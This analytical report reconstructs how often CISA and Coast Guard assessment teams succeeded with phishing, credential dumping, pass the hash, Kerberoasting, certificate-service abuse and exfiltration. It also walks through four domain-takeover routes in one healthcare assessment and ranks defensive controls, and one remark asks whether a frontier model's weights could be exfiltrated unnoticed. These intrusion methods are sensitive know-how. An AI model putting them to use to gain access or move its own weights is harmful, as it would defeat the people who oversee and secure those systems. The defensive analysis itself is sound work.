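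A break-in still depends on someone falling for the email, so none of these results is the chance of a break-in. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *2023 Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment* reports that recipients clicked on 10.8% of the phishing emails its teams sent, and that 6.7% of those who clicked entered a username and password on the fake page. Multiplying these rates gives 0.72%, or one set of credentials for about every 138 emails.

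Each phishing email had a 0.72% chance of yielding credentials, but an attacker needs only one success. If recipients act independently, the chance that 150 emails yield at least one set of credentials is 1 − (1 − 0.0072)¹⁵⁰, or about 66%. With 1,000 emails it is above 99%. The Coast Guard does not give the number of emails per organisation, but its teams gained access through phishing in 66% of their assessments that year, so mailings of around 150 emails would account for the result.

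The two sets of figures also give a rough success rate for emails that carry malware. If 10.8% of emails lead to a click and the device's defences stop 78% of what recipients open, about 2.4% of emails would result in the attacker's code running. Again assuming that each email succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one success would be about 21% with ten emails and 91% with a hundred. This estimate combines figures for maritime organisations in one year with figures for CISA's wider group in another, so it gives an order of magnitude at best.

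### What the Coast Guard found per mission

The Coast Guard's reports are more useful here than CISA's charts because they give several results as shares of assessments. Each report covers a calendar year. The organisations assessed are ports, shipping companies and other maritime businesses, many of them in energy or chemicals. The teams made 18 assessments in 2023 and 24 in 2024, so one organisation's result can change a percentage by four to six points.

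| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through phishing | 66% | 45% or 53% | 53% | Assessments or missions |
| Default credentials | 94.4% | 71% | – | Organisations where the team found any in use |
| Passwords cracked | 60.1% | 46.9% | 4,605 in number | Captured hashes, from all organisations together |

In 2023, "phishing for information", ATT&CK's term for tricking people into giving away a password rather than running malware, worked in 12 of the 18 assessments. The teams also gained access with valid accounts in half of the assessments, using leaked credentials or default logins. In most cases where they found default logins, the logins were on important devices that anyone on the internet could reach.

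The two groups of organisations must have overlapped, but the Coast Guard does not say by how much, so the teams got in from outside at at least 12 of the 18 organisations and possibly all of them. The Coast Guard's 50% for valid accounts is a better guide to what an outsider can do than CISA's 0.94, because the Coast Guard links its figure to how the teams obtained the accounts.

U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command gives two figures for how often its teams gained initial access by phishing in 2024. The figure is 53% of missions on its summary page, but 45% in the chapter on assessments, down from 66% the year before. The 45% is safer to use because it matches 11 of the 24 assessments, with the decimals cut off. No whole number of the 24 assessments gives 53%, and neither does any whole number of the 42 missions of all kinds that the teams completed, which included hunts for intruders and responses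 to real attacks. Eight of the 15 assessments that covered only office IT, and not industrial control systems, would give 53%, but that may be a coincidence.

The rate fell from 12 of 18 in 2023 to 11 of 24, but chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five, and the Coast Guard's teams assessed different organisations each year. The Coast Guard interprets the decline as a sign that maritime organisations are getting better at resisting phishing. It may be right, and its teams also noted fewer clicks.

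In 2023, 44% of the organisations had multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. In 2024, about 37% did. The evidence is therefore weaker than the Coast Guard's summary suggests when it credits "widespread adoption" with part of the improvement. The teams got around multi-factor authentication at roughly half of the organisations that had it in 2024, so on these figures, fewer than one organisation in five had a second factor that the teams did not get around. Their methods included sending the user repeated approval requests until the user accepted one, and stealing the browser cookie that shows a website that someone has already logged in.

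Before external tests in 2024, the teams searched commercial intelligence services and criminal marketplaces for the host's credentials. In many cases they found some for sale that would have let a buyer in, a route that email filters can't block. The teams also got in through unpatched or outdated internet-facing services, which they said were often the most critical findings in a report.

The report on 2025 came out in June 2026. In *High-tech boardings and old-school threats*, the Coast Guard's own account of the report, Murray (2026) writes that the teams got into an operator's systems 53% of the time with a simple phishing attack. Murray does not give the denominator, but it cannot be the 42 operations that Sivesind (2026) counts for the year in *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report*, because 22 of 42 is 52% and 23 is 55%. It is most likely the smaller number of missions that included a phishing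 test. Sivesind also reports that phishing contributed to 43% of maritime incidents, but that is a share of the real attacks that companies reported, not a success rate.

At face value, phishing gave the Coast Guard's teams access in about two-thirds, then just under half, then just over half of their tests. CISA's phishing links worked in 45.5% of assessments in fiscal 2019 and in at most 60% in fiscal 2023. The results are fairly close, even though the organisations are different and the tests differ slightly. A reasonable estimate is that a competent team running a short test has a roughly even chance of getting in by phishing alone, and other ways in can only raise its overall chance.

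The Coast Guard's data also cast some doubt on whether testers record a technique only once per organisation. In 2023 its teams made only 18 assessments but recorded 23 findings for valid accounts and 30 for guessing or cracking passwords. If these findings went into CISA's database in the same form, some of the ratios in the table of CISA's results are higher than the true shares of assessments. Coast Guard assessments were a small part of CISA's total, so the effect would be modest unless CISA's own teams recorded findings the same way.

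### Default and cracked passwords

Default credentials and cracked passwords appear beside the phishing figures on the Coast Guard's summary pages, but neither is a rate of entry from outside. A default password counts wherever the team finds it, whether on a firewall facing the internet or on a printer in a back office. The fall from 94.4% to 71% means that teams found at least one at 17 of 18 organisations in 2023 and at 17 of 24 in 2024. Chance is a less likely explanation here than for phishing, so practice may really have improved. (The 2024 summary page has a second 71%, for the yearly rise in cyberattacks using stolen credentials, which has nothing to do with the first.)

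Teams usually crack passwords later in an attack, once they are inside. The 46.9% for 2024 is the share of captured hashes that the teams turned back into passwords. They had about 17,000 hashes from all the organisations combined, so one large company with weak passwords could shift the result a lot. They used consumer hardware and free software, and in the body of the report the Coast Guard gives 46% within 96 hours. The 60.1% for 2023 came from a similar number of hashes but with a limit of "less than one week", so the shorter time in 2024 may explain part of the decline.

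U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command found that 97.1% of the passwords cracked in 2023 met the usual rule of containing at least three of four character types (capitals, lower-case letters, numbers and symbols). But 91.4% were short, with 12 characters or fewer, and the hosts required only seven on average. Nearly half of the hosts also set no limit on failed logins, which lets an outsider keep guessing passwords at any of those hosts' internet-facing login pages.

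CISA said that assessors cracked into domain administrator accounts in 89% of assessments. The Coast Guard's own description supports a weaker claim. Its teams cracked hashes of some kind in 89% of assessments, and used an administrator's account when they had cracked one, but it doesn't say how often that happened.

For 2025, Murray reports 4,605 cracked passwords, 28 of them for privileged or service accounts, but not the number of hashes captured, which is needed for a comparison with the earlier rates. The 28 are the most valuable to an intruder, but they could be nearly all or only a small fraction of the privileged passwords whose hashes the teams captured.

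## Which techniques worked once assessors were inside?

Once CISA's teams had a foothold, they mostly stole a password or a password hash, logged in to another machine with it, and repeated the process until they reached valuable data. They seldom needed to exploit a software flaw.

The table lists the leading techniques. The fiscal 2019 figures are shares of the 44 assessments. For later years, the first figure in each cell is a share of the recorded successes under the same tactic. The second is the highest possible share of assessments in which the technique worked, calculated as before from the smallest total of successes that fits.

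| Technique | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-resolution poisoning | 68.2% | – | 19.9%; 54% | 17%; – | 12.55%; 61% |
| Credential dumping | 88.6% | – | 20.6%; 56% | – | 13.85%; 67% |
| Valid accounts (privilege escalation) | 25.0% | 37.5%; 32% | 47.4%; 64% | 42.9%; – | 44.69%; 71% |
| Process injection (privilege escalation) | – | – | 19.7%; 27% | – | 17.70%; 28% |
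| Pass the hash | 61.4% | 29.8%; 68% | 27.3%; 47% | 27% to 30%; – | 26.55%; 54% |
| Remote desktop | – | 25%; 57% | 17.5%; 30% | – | at most 12.76%; 26% |
| Data from shared drives | – | 30.5%; 49% | 33.1%; 40% | – | 41.83%; 61% |
| Data from local systems | – | 32.2%; 51% | 28.7%; 35% | – | 28.85%; 42% |
| Exfiltration over the command channel | – | 68.2%; – | 65.6%; 36% | 71%; – | 41.46%; 36% |

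A dash means there is no usable figure. The ceilings for fiscal 2020 are the least certain, because CISA gave only two or three percentages for most tactics in that year's analysis.

### Running code and mapping the network

An intruder who has taken over an office computer first needs to run code on it. CISA's chart for fiscal 2021 shows that the teams most often used Mshta, a Windows program that runs small web-style applications (12.7% of execution successes), and PowerShell, Windows' scripting language (12.4%). In fiscal 2023, the command line was the most common named technique, at 10.3%, just ahead of methods that depend on a user opening a file or link.

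Administrators use Windows' built-in tools every day, so a harmful script run through one of them attracts less attention than an unfamiliar program would. The main defence is an allowlist, which blocks every program and script the organisation hasn't approved. CISA's teams avoid malware as a matter of policy, which partly explains why built-in tools feature so prominently in their assessments.

Next, the intruder needs to know what else is on the network. By default, an ordinary employee's account can read the directory's lists of users, groups and computers. It can also read the password rules, which help with guessing because they eliminate many candidates. The teams recorded nearly ten discovery successes per assessment in fiscal 2023, and no technique accounted for more than 8% of them. An organisation can't easily stop these lookups, since its own computers depend on them. But it can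 divide the network into segments, so that an intruder in one segment sees little of the others.

### Stealing credentials

The false replies in name-resolution poisoning exploit a fallback in Windows. When a computer can't find a server through the normal name service, perhaps because someone mistyped the name, it sends the query to all the machines on its local network and can't check the reply. It then automatically tries to log in to the machine that replied, sending it a value calculated from the user's password hash and a random number.

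The attacker can test password guesses against that value, or relay the login to a real server while it is still in progress and get in as the user without learning the password. Most networks with a working name service don't need the fallback, and turning it off prevents the false answers. Requiring computers to sign their messages to servers prevents the relay.

Credential dumping means copying passwords, hashes or login tickets out of a computer's memory or storage. Windows keeps these credentials in memory after a login so that users don't have to retype their password for every file server. Someone with administrator rights on the machine can usually read them, including those of other people who have logged in there. If a senior administrator logs in to an employee's laptop to fix a problem, an intruder on that laptop may get credentials that work on thousands of machines.

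In fiscal 2019, credential dumping worked at 39 of 44 organisations. It usually requires administrator rights, so the teams must have had those rights on at least one computer at most of the 39. Such rights are much easier to get than control of the whole domain, but getting them is often the step before it.

CISA split credential dumping between two labels in the fiscal 2021 chart, "OS Credential Dumping" at 13.1% and "Credential Dumping" at 7.5%. Combined, these percentages are consistent with 63 successes, slightly more than the 61 for poisoning. Poisoning looks like the most successful way of stealing credentials that year only because of the split.

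Even so, dumping seems to have become less common. It appeared in 89% of assessments in fiscal 2019, but in at most 56% in fiscal 2021 and 67% in fiscal 2023, if the reconstructed totals are right. A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Security software may have become better at protecting the memory in question, or the teams may have needed dumping less often because they had already found a password elsewhere. The charts don't show which explanation is right.

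Assessors also found passwords in ordinary files. People often write passwords into settings files so that scripts and applications can log in unattended, and employees keep lists of passwords in spreadsheets. Searching files for passwords accounted for 47 (15.4%) of the credential-access successes in fiscal 2021, so it worked at no more than 42% of the organisations. CISA recommends searching shared folders for such files every month. An organisation also has to change any password it finds, because an intruder may already have a copy.

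Kerberoasting is named after Kerberos, the Windows login system that issues the electronic vouchers described earlier, called *tickets*. Any user in the domain can request a ticket for a service such as a database. The domain controller encrypts part of the ticket with a key derived from the password of the account that runs the service. An attacker with any employee's login can therefore request the ticket and guess the service account's password offline, without causing any failed logins.

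Service accounts make good targets because they often have passwords that people chose years ago and more rights than they need. In fiscal 2021, Kerberoasting accounted for 34 successes, or 11.1% of the total, so it worked in at most 30% of assessments. Long random passwords are infeasible to guess, and Windows can generate and change them automatically for many services.

Network sniffing, or reading traffic as it passes, accounted for another 10.1% of credential-access successes in fiscal 2021. It yields passwords directly when an old application sends them unencrypted.

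For fiscal 2023, CISA names only dumping (14% of successes) and poisoning (13%) in its written analysis. The largest share in the chart is 15.01%, so it must belong to another technique. The most likely candidate is passwords in files, which ranked second in fiscal 2021, but the text of the chart file doesn't link the numbers to their labels.

### Gaining more rights and keeping them

The teams most often escalated privileges by logging in with an account that already had the rights they wanted. They might have found its password in a settings file, cracked it from a stolen hash, or tried the manufacturer's default.

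Assessors escalated privileges with valid accounts in 25.0% of assessments in fiscal 2019, and valid accounts made up 37.5% of privilege escalation successes in fiscal 2020. These figures don't establish an increase, because the second is a share of successes rather than of assessments. It fits 12 successes in 37 assessments, so valid accounts worked in at most 32% of assessments that year. That ceiling rose to 64% in fiscal 2021, when CISA appears to have counted the same logins under every tactic they could serve. The chart therefore doesn't show how many of that year's 72 logins gave a team more rights than it had before.

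CISA's fiscal 2023 analysis concluded that assessors had used valid accounts mainly for initial access in earlier years, but in 2023 also found chances to use them to escalate privileges, evade defences and move between machines. CISA's own figures show little sign of this change, since valid accounts were already the leading technique for privilege escalation in fiscal 2020 and 2021, and for defence evasion in fiscal 2021. The conclusion also says, more convincingly, that an attacker "can do a lot with a small number of credentials" obtained early.

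Working passwords also help intruders keep their access, which is called persistence. An intruder who has one can log in again, through remote desktop or webmail for example, without leaving a hidden program behind. Hidden files were the second most common persistence technique in fiscal 2023, at about 15% of successes. In fiscal 2021, 6% of successes came from changing an existing account's rights and 5% from creating a new account.

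Process injection means executing code inside a program that is already running. The code can then use that program's memory and sometimes its permissions, and security software may attribute the activity to the trusted program. CISA recommends security software that can block process injection.

The published share for process injection under privilege escalation fell slightly, from 19.7% in fiscal 2021 to 17.7% in fiscal 2023. Both figures are upper limits, and they are weak evidence that injection itself gave the teams higher privileges, because CISA describes its purpose as getting past defences and the same double counting probably affects the fiscal 2021 figure.

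In a related technique, attackers copy access tokens, which Windows attaches to running programs to record whose rights they have. Copying a token from an administrator's program gives the attacker's program the same rights. This technique made up 15.6% of privilege escalation successes in fiscal 2020, and a slightly broader category made up 16.4% in fiscal 2021. Organisations can make this harder by limiting which accounts may create tokens and by running fewer programs with administrator rights.

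### Moving from machine to machine

Pass the hash, which means logging in with a stolen password hash instead of the password, works especially well where an IT department has set up all its computers from one master copy. Each computer then has the same local administrator password, and because Windows computes these hashes the same way on every computer, each also has the same hash. An attacker who steals the hash from one computer can use it to log in to all the others.

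Giving every machine a different local administrator password prevents this, and CISA recommends a Microsoft tool that does so. The tool doesn't stop an intruder who steals the hash of a domain account, because such an account may work on many machines by design. So CISA also advises against making any domain user a local administrator on several computers.

In fiscal 2019, the teams copied credentials from a machine (credential dumping) at 39 of the 44 organisations and used a hash to log in without the password (pass the hash) at 27. Those figures add up to 22 more than 44, so both techniques must have worked at 22 or more organisations, which is at least half. The later charts no longer give shares of assessments, so they don't allow this calculation.

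Pass the hash's published share of lateral-movement successes has stayed between about 27% and 30% since fiscal 2020. The upper bound on its share of assessments has varied more, from 47% to 68%, with no clear trend.

Pass the ticket is the equivalent technique for Kerberos tickets. The teams recorded four successes with it in fiscal 2021 and 50 in fiscal 2023, which is a rise from 0.04 to 0.35 per assessment. One possible reason is that more networks had restricted logins with hashes, which pushed the teams towards tickets. The teams may also have become more careful about recording the two techniques separately. CISA doesn't discuss the increase in its analysis.

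Remote desktop lets someone see and control another computer over the network. IT departments use it routinely, so an intruder with a valid password looks much like a member of staff. Remote desktop's share of lateral-movement successes fell from 25% in fiscal 2020 to 17.5% in fiscal 2021 and to at most 12.76% in fiscal 2023.

CISA recommends turning off remote desktop where nobody needs it and requiring multi-factor authentication for any remaining use. It also recommends firewall rules on each computer that limit which other machines can connect. Employees' laptops rarely need to connect to one another, so blocking those connections disrupts little work, and it also hinders pass the hash. Multi-factor authentication is less useful against pass the hash because the Windows services that accept a hash usually don't require a second factor.

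### Finding the data and getting it out

Most of the data the teams collected came from shared drives and from the disks and databases of machines they had already reached. Shared drives were the larger source in fiscal 2021 and 2023, with 33.1% and 41.83% of collection successes. CISA explained in its fiscal 2020 analysis that the weakness is wrongly set permissions, which let users open folders they shouldn't, and not the ability to read shared folders over the network.

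Correct permissions stop an intruder who has only an ordinary account, but not one who has taken over the account of someone entitled to the data. Encryption has the same limit if that account can decrypt the files. This is why CISA wrote in both its fiscal 2020 and 2021 analyses that collection "cannot be directly remediated". It recommended stopping the intruder before or after collection, and placing decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so that opening one raises an alarm.

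The teams usually sent data out through the connection they were already using to control the machines (command and control). Firewalls tend to block connections coming into a network from the internet but allow many going out, so the attacker's program connects from inside, often using ordinary web traffic. In fiscal 2020, common protocols like this accounted for 42% of command-and-control successes. The most common technique in fiscal 2021 was using unusual ports (ports are numbered channels for particular kinds of traffic), at 15.3%. In fiscal 2023, it was using common ports, at 18.9%. The success of both approaches suggests that many networks placed few restrictions on outgoing traffic.

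This command channel accounted for 68.2%, 65.6% and 71% of exfiltration successes in fiscal 2020 to 2022, and 41% in fiscal 2023. Its share fell that year because the teams recorded more successes with other methods, including separate protocols, which accounted for 14%. The drop is not evidence of better defences, because the channel worked in at most 36% of assessments in both fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2023.

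CISA notes that its teams don't want to take large amounts of data, and a team that has reached a sensitive file has often made its point without copying it. A ceiling of 36% therefore doesn't mean that the other 64% of networks would have stopped the transfer. The figures also don't show whether anyone would notice a transfer as large as a frontier model's weights.

CISA recommends allowing only the outgoing traffic that each part of the network needs. It also suggests decrypting web traffic at the border to inspect it, and using data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive data on its way out. Inspection is weaker than limiting traffic, because an attacker can encrypt the data separately before sending it. A server that can't connect to the internet is harder to steal from, because the intruder must first move the file to a machine that can.

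### Credentials and built-in features versus software flaws

Most of these techniques use Windows as Microsoft designed it, to keep credentials in memory, issue tickets to any user and let administrators control other machines. Patching therefore doesn't stop most of the leading techniques, although changing settings and limiting accounts can.

ATT&CK lists exploiting software flaws under its own techniques, so it's possible to estimate how much exploitation contributed. Across privilege escalation and lateral movement combined, it accounted for 17 of 116 successes in fiscal 2020 (15%) and 18 of 346 in fiscal 2021 (5%). In fiscal 2023 it accounted for between 4% and 11%, a range because it's unclear which of the chart's numbers belong to which labels. There is also no sign that the flaws were previously unknown. CISA advises installing updates to fix them, which wouldn't help against a flaw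 that the manufacturer had not yet discovered.

This pattern is partly due to the teams' preference for easy methods that don't disrupt the host. An exploit can crash the machine it targets, so teams with a stolen password had little reason to try anything riskier. The figures show that exploits were rarely necessary on these networks, but they don't show whether exploits would have worked. A capable attacker would probably use exploits more often on a network with much better control of credentials, and the RVA results offer little guidance on how well that would work.

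Real intruders also rely heavily on credentials. In one confirmed break-in at a water utility, which CISA describes in its fiscal 2023 analysis, the Chinese group Volt Typhoon used an administrator's credentials to connect through the utility's remote-access service and then to open a remote desktop session. Over nine months, the group moved to several servers, took credentials from the domain controller and copied data from a file server. Volt Typhoon exploits flaws in internet-facing equipment to get into networks, but rarely uses malware once inside.

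### What happened when a technique failed?

Pass the hash worked at 27 of 44 organisations in fiscal 2019. CISA's charts leave out failed attempts, so nobody outside CISA can tell what happened at the other 17. The team may have tried it and been stopped by a defence, may already have had an administrator's password and not needed the hash, or may never have got far enough to steal one.

The difference matters for judging defences. The chart would show the same figure whether the teams tried pass the hash at all 44 organisations and succeeded at 61% of them, or tried it at only 30 and succeeded at 90%. A rarely recorded technique could likewise be highly reliable but seldom needed.

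An organisation that blocks the most common technique may not be much safer. Suppose a team can get an administrator's password by poisoning or by Kerberoasting, and tries poisoning first because it's easier. The records will show many successes with poisoning and few with Kerberoasting. If the organisation turns off the Windows fallback that poisoning relies on, the team switches to Kerberoasting and gets the same password. To make a real difference, a control has to block most of the alternatives at one step or interrupt several steps.

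### Controls that interrupt several steps

In the fiscal 2023 chart, CISA matches each tactic with recommended controls. Log collection appears under eight of the 11 tactics, more than any other control. But logs only help if someone notices the intruder in time, and they don't block anything themselves. Of the preventive controls, network segmentation, phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication and unique credentials each appear under three tactics. (Phishing-resistant methods, such as a hardware key, work only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful.)

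The next table combines CISA's recommendations with the mechanisms described above.

| Control | Techniques or steps it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate administrator accounts, used only on dedicated machines | Credential dumping, privilege escalation, pass the hash, pass the ticket | Attacks on the dedicated machines |
| A different local administrator password on each machine | Pass the hash with local accounts, reuse of a cracked password | Stolen hashes of domain accounts |
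| Long, random passwords for service accounts | Kerberoasting, password guessing | Passwords left in files, credentials copied from memory |
| Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | Initial access, persistence, remote desktop | Services that accept a hash or ticket alone |
| Segmentation, with strict limits on outgoing traffic | Discovery, lateral movement, command and control, exfiltration | Connections that the organisation has to allow |

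Separate administrator accounts probably offer the most protection against the attack path CISA's teams used most often. That path depends on finding a powerful credential on an ordinary machine, and intruders will find far fewer of these if administrators never log in to ordinary machines. Segmentation does more to protect a particular file, because it can still stop an intruder who has stolen several passwords. It fails if the intruder takes over an account or machine that is allowed to cross the boundary.

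This ranking is based on how the attacks work, because CISA doesn't publish which hosts had which controls. Without that information, nobody can calculate how much any of these measures reduced the teams' success. The closest thing to such a measurement is the Coast Guard's finding that in 2024 its teams got around multi-factor authentication at about half of the organisations that had it, which suggests that having a control doesn't guarantee that it works.

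## How often did assessors gain control of a whole domain?

CISA's yearly analyses and charts for fiscal 2019 to 2023 do not give the share of assessments in which the team gained domain control (administrator power over the whole directory). Other evidence suggests that a team that starts inside a network takes over the domain more often than not, but nobody outside CISA can give a firm figure.

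CISA ought to know how many of its tests ended with control of a whole domain. In its advisory on the healthcare organisation it tested in January 2023, CISA writes that the team's goal in an internal penetration test is to compromise the domain, which means getting the rights of a domain administrator or of an enterprise administrator, whose powers cover a group of linked domains. The team therefore knows after every such test whether it succeeded, and CISA could publish the yearly total in one line.

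CISA probably omits how often assessors gained control of a whole domain because it sorts its results by ATT&CK tactic, and domain control is a possible result of several steps rather than a tactic. The charts show which steps worked but not how far any one team got.

As noted earlier, the Coast Guard's own account supports only the claim that its teams cracked hashes of some kind in 89% of assessments. The written analysis of fiscal 2023 says they cracked their way into domain administrator accounts in 89% of assessments, which makes the figure look like the missing rate of domain control.

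### What the nearest figures can show

Of the techniques in the fiscal 2019 chart that come close to domain control, credential dumping worked most often, in 88.6% of assessments (39 of 44). This implies that the teams had administrator rights on at least one machine at most of those 39 organisations, but not that they had them on the domain. Whether they could go on to control the domain depended on whose credentials were on the machine, since one used only by a receptionist would yield only the receptionist's password.

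The 88.6% figure is also not an upper limit on domain control, because an intruder can take over a domain without dumping credentials. CISA's team did so at the healthcare organisation by cracking the password of a service account with administrator rights.

The figures for privilege escalation have a similar weakness. In fiscal 2023 the teams recorded 226 successes under that tactic in 143 assessments, or about 1.6 per assessment. A success can mean going from ordinary user to administrator of one laptop or of the whole domain, and the charts don't separate the two.

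The fiscal 2020 count of privilege escalations doesn't limit how many domain takeovers there could have been, because a team could evidently take a domain without adding to that count. In the healthcare advisory, CISA describes four separate domain takeovers but lists only one entry under privilege escalation. The steps of the other three appear under tactics such as credential access and defence evasion. The published percentages for fiscal 2020 fit a total of 32 privilege escalations in 37 assessments, which would mean that teams took the domain in at most 86% of assessments only if every takeover involved at least one recorded escalation.

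### The healthcare assessment from outside

The advisory is the most detailed public account of a single RVA. Because it covers only one case, which CISA presumably chose because it was instructive, it can't be used to estimate how often assessors gain control of a whole domain. It is still useful because the external and internal tests had opposite results.

During the week of external testing, the team found no significant weakness in the organisation's internet-facing systems. It then sent phishing emails carrying malicious files. Browser protections, policy settings and antivirus software blocked most of them. Some reached the disk, but the antivirus software caught them when they tried to run. A few seemed to get past the defences on the machine but never connected to the team's server, either because they were incompatible with the system or because something at the network's border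 blocked the connection.

The team switched to stealing passwords. It sent staff an email about verifying tax information, with a link to a fake login form, and 12 people entered their credentials. The team couldn't use any of these credentials because the accounts gave access to very little that was reachable from the internet, and the organisation's cloud accounts required multi-factor authentication.

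A real attacker might have done better with the same 12 passwords. CISA's operating procedures at the time excluded certain attacks in which the fake site passes everything the user types, including the second factor, to the real one. CISA notes that existing tools for this could have defeated the kind of multi-factor authentication in use. The external result therefore shows only that the assessors did not succeed within a week under these rules.

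### The healthcare assessment from inside

The team began the internal week with a connection to the organisation's network but no valid account on its domain. In some ways this is a worse starting position than after a successful phishing email, since the victim is normally logged in. It is better in that the team could use its own computer, with its own tools and none of the organisation's security software.

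From there the team took control of the domain by four different routes.

| Route | How the team got its first login | How it became domain administrator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name-resolution poisoning captured 55 password hashes, and the team cracked a service account's weak password | Kerberoasting, which gave the password of another service account with administrator rights |
| 2 | A printer still had its default password, and the team made it send out the domain login stored on it | The directory's certificate service issued the team a certificate in an administrator's name |
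| 3 | The team tried common passwords on all accounts and got into two ordinary ones | The team made a domain controller log in to its machine, and passed that login on to the certificate service |
| 4 | None needed | The team relayed an administrator's login to another machine and copied the passwords of two more administrators from it |

Routes 2 and 3 use Active Directory's certificate service, which CISA's yearly charts barely cover. An organisation can run this service to issue electronic certificates that users and machines can present instead of a password. Templates determine who may request which kind of certificate. At this organisation, any logged-in user could change one of the templates and request a certificate in somebody else's name.

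Certificates from the template couldn't be used to log in, so the team changed that setting, requested a certificate in the name of a domain administrator, and changed the setting back. It then used the certificate to log in to the domain controller as that administrator and retrieve the account's password hash.

In route 3, the team obtained a certificate for the domain controller itself. Domain controllers copy password hashes to one another so that each has a complete set. The team posed as one of them, requested the hash of the same administrator's account, and received it.

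A fifth route did not give the team control of the domain. The team copied a local administrator's password hash from the server it had taken over with EternalBlue and used it to access several other machines, some of which held sensitive information. This was the only route that began with a missing patch. The other four relied on weak or default passwords and insecure settings.

CISA presents the routes one at a time, but an attacker could also mix their steps. Routes 1 to 3 each use a different way to get an ordinary login and a different way to turn it into administrator rights. Any of the three logins would have worked with any of the three later steps, which makes nine possible routes, or ten with the relay in route 4.

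Counting them this way shows how little a single repair would have achieved:

- Turning off the Windows fallback that poisoning exploits would have removed four of the ten routes, including the relay.
- Securing the certificate service would have removed six.
- Doing both would still have left two, because the team could have started from the printer or a guessed password and gone on to Kerberoasting.

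CISA credits the organisation with effective antivirus software, tools for detecting attacks on individual machines, strong wireless protocols, network segmentation and a small presence on the internet. Its staff noticed some of the team's activity. But the domain rules allowed passwords of only eight characters, and three service accounts had domain administrator rights that they may not have needed. Managing directory settings is a different job from maintaining outer defences, and often falls to different people, so an organisation can do one well and the other badly.

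The team also had promising leads that it didn't finish pursuing. It obtained the settings files of several network devices, which contained encrypted passwords that it couldn't crack in the time available. It also found two systems whose permissions could have led to control of the domain under the right circumstances, but it lost access to one of them. An intruder with more time would have had more than four ways to take over the domain.

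### What the case reveals about the charts

The advisory also helps explain why valid accounts have so many successes under initial access in the yearly results. CISA lists the printer's default password under initial access, as a use of valid accounts, although the team found it during the week of internal testing and never got in from outside.

The test was in fiscal 2023. If CISA recorded it in that year's data in the same way, at least one of the 135 initial-access successes with valid accounts came from this organisation, even though it had kept the team out. That would be an example of the count mixing break-ins from outside with logins from inside, as suggested earlier.

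CISA says it generally starts its own assessments without a valid domain account. This also makes it less likely that the teams were logging accounts the hosts gave them for the internal test. The Coast Guard does start with an ordinary user's rights, but its assessments are a small part of the total.

### The 2014 report on the same service

RVAs predate CISA, which Congress created in 2018. DHS's *National Cybersecurity Assessment and Technical Services (NCATS) Year-End Engagement Report 2014* covers 39 RVAs from fiscal 2014, when the programme had just expanded from federal agencies to state and local bodies and critical infrastructure. Organisations requested the assessments, as they do now, and the department warned that the results did not give a comprehensive picture of any sector.

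The department's report contains no rate of domain control. The assessors recorded 344 findings and rated 46 critical and 136 high, which is nearly five serious findings per assessment. But the department defined a high finding as one that might give an intruder full control of "the targeted device", which, like credential dumping, involves one machine and not necessarily the whole domain.

Assessors found easily guessable credentials in 46% of the 2014 RVAs, which fits 18 of 39. This is one of the few figures in the series that is a share of assessments. It suggests that at around half of the organisations, an intruder with no account could have got one by guessing, before trying anything else. At the healthcare organisation, route 3 began with a guessed password. The 2014 figure does not show what the guessed accounts would have given access to, and it is more than a decade old.

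Assessors found 74% of the critical weaknesses only through manual testing. Automated scanners check machines one by one for known faults, but a route to control of the domain often combines faults that look minor on their own. In the healthcare advisory, for example, a printer with its default password was a medium finding. An organisation that relies on scanning may therefore not know that such a route exists.

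### Assessments of the government's most valuable systems

CISA also runs RVAs on federal "high-value assets", which are systems or information that an agency needs for its essential work, or whose loss could seriously harm national security, the economy or public confidence. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' information security, reports on them to Congress each year under a law called FISMA.

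Agencies don't volunteer for these assessments. According to OMB's *FISMA FY 2018 Annual Report to Congress*, every agency has to submit a ranked list of its high-value assets. OMB and the Department of Homeland Security combine the lists and choose which agencies to assess. This avoids the bias of testing only organisations that asked for a test, although the sample isn't random.

An assessment consists of an architecture review, in which the assessors examine the system's design with the agency, and an RVA of the system and the infrastructure around it. OMB's *FISMA FY 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2022) explains that CISA merged the two into a single procedure in fiscal 2021 because the pandemic made repeated visits difficult. The number of assessments still fell by 24% that year, which implies about 60 in fiscal 2020.

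None of the reports for fiscal 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023 gives a rate of domain control, or of access to the valuable system itself, for these assessments. OMB publishes the number of findings and the five most common ones.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Findings | Findings per assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 61 | 356 | 5.8 |
| 2019 | 71 | 448 | 6.3 |
| 2021 | 46 | 263 | 5.7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 433 | 9.0 |
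| 2023 | 37 | 349 | 9.4 |

The architecture reviews, rather than attacks, produced 221 of the 356 findings in fiscal 2018 and 204 of the 448 in fiscal 2019. The 71 assessments in fiscal 2019 outnumber the 44 RVAs in CISA's chart for that year, so either some of the 71 were architecture reviews alone or CISA left some RVAs out of the chart.

OMB's *FISMA FY 2022 Annual Report to Congress* (2023) shows that findings per visit rose from 5.7 to 9 in fiscal 2022 but doesn't explain why. The merged procedure was already in use the year before, so the merger isn't the cause. The systems may have been weaker, or the assessors may have been more thorough once they could visit freely again.

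More findings don't necessarily mean more domain takeovers. The healthcare advisory lists 17 weaknesses, seven of which helped the team take the domain. Another organisation could have 17 weaknesses that don't help an attacker do this, or just three that are enough to reach an administrator's account.

The lists of common findings are a little more informative. OMB's *FISMA FY 2019 Annual Report to Congress* includes reuse of administrator passwords, weak password policies and insecure default settings among the top five findings from the RVAs. In the healthcare case, these three weaknesses helped the team get its first logins, crack a service account and move between machines.

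OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* ranks insecure "group policy preferences" fifth among the most common findings on systems the government considers its most valuable. Group policy is how a domain pushes settings to its computers. An old feature stored passwords, often an administrator's, in files that every user of the domain could read, encrypted with a key that Microsoft had made public. If that is the fault the assessors meant, it gives anyone with an ordinary login a short route to administrator rights. But OMB gives only the ranking, so the fault could have turned up in most of the 37 assessments or in a handful.

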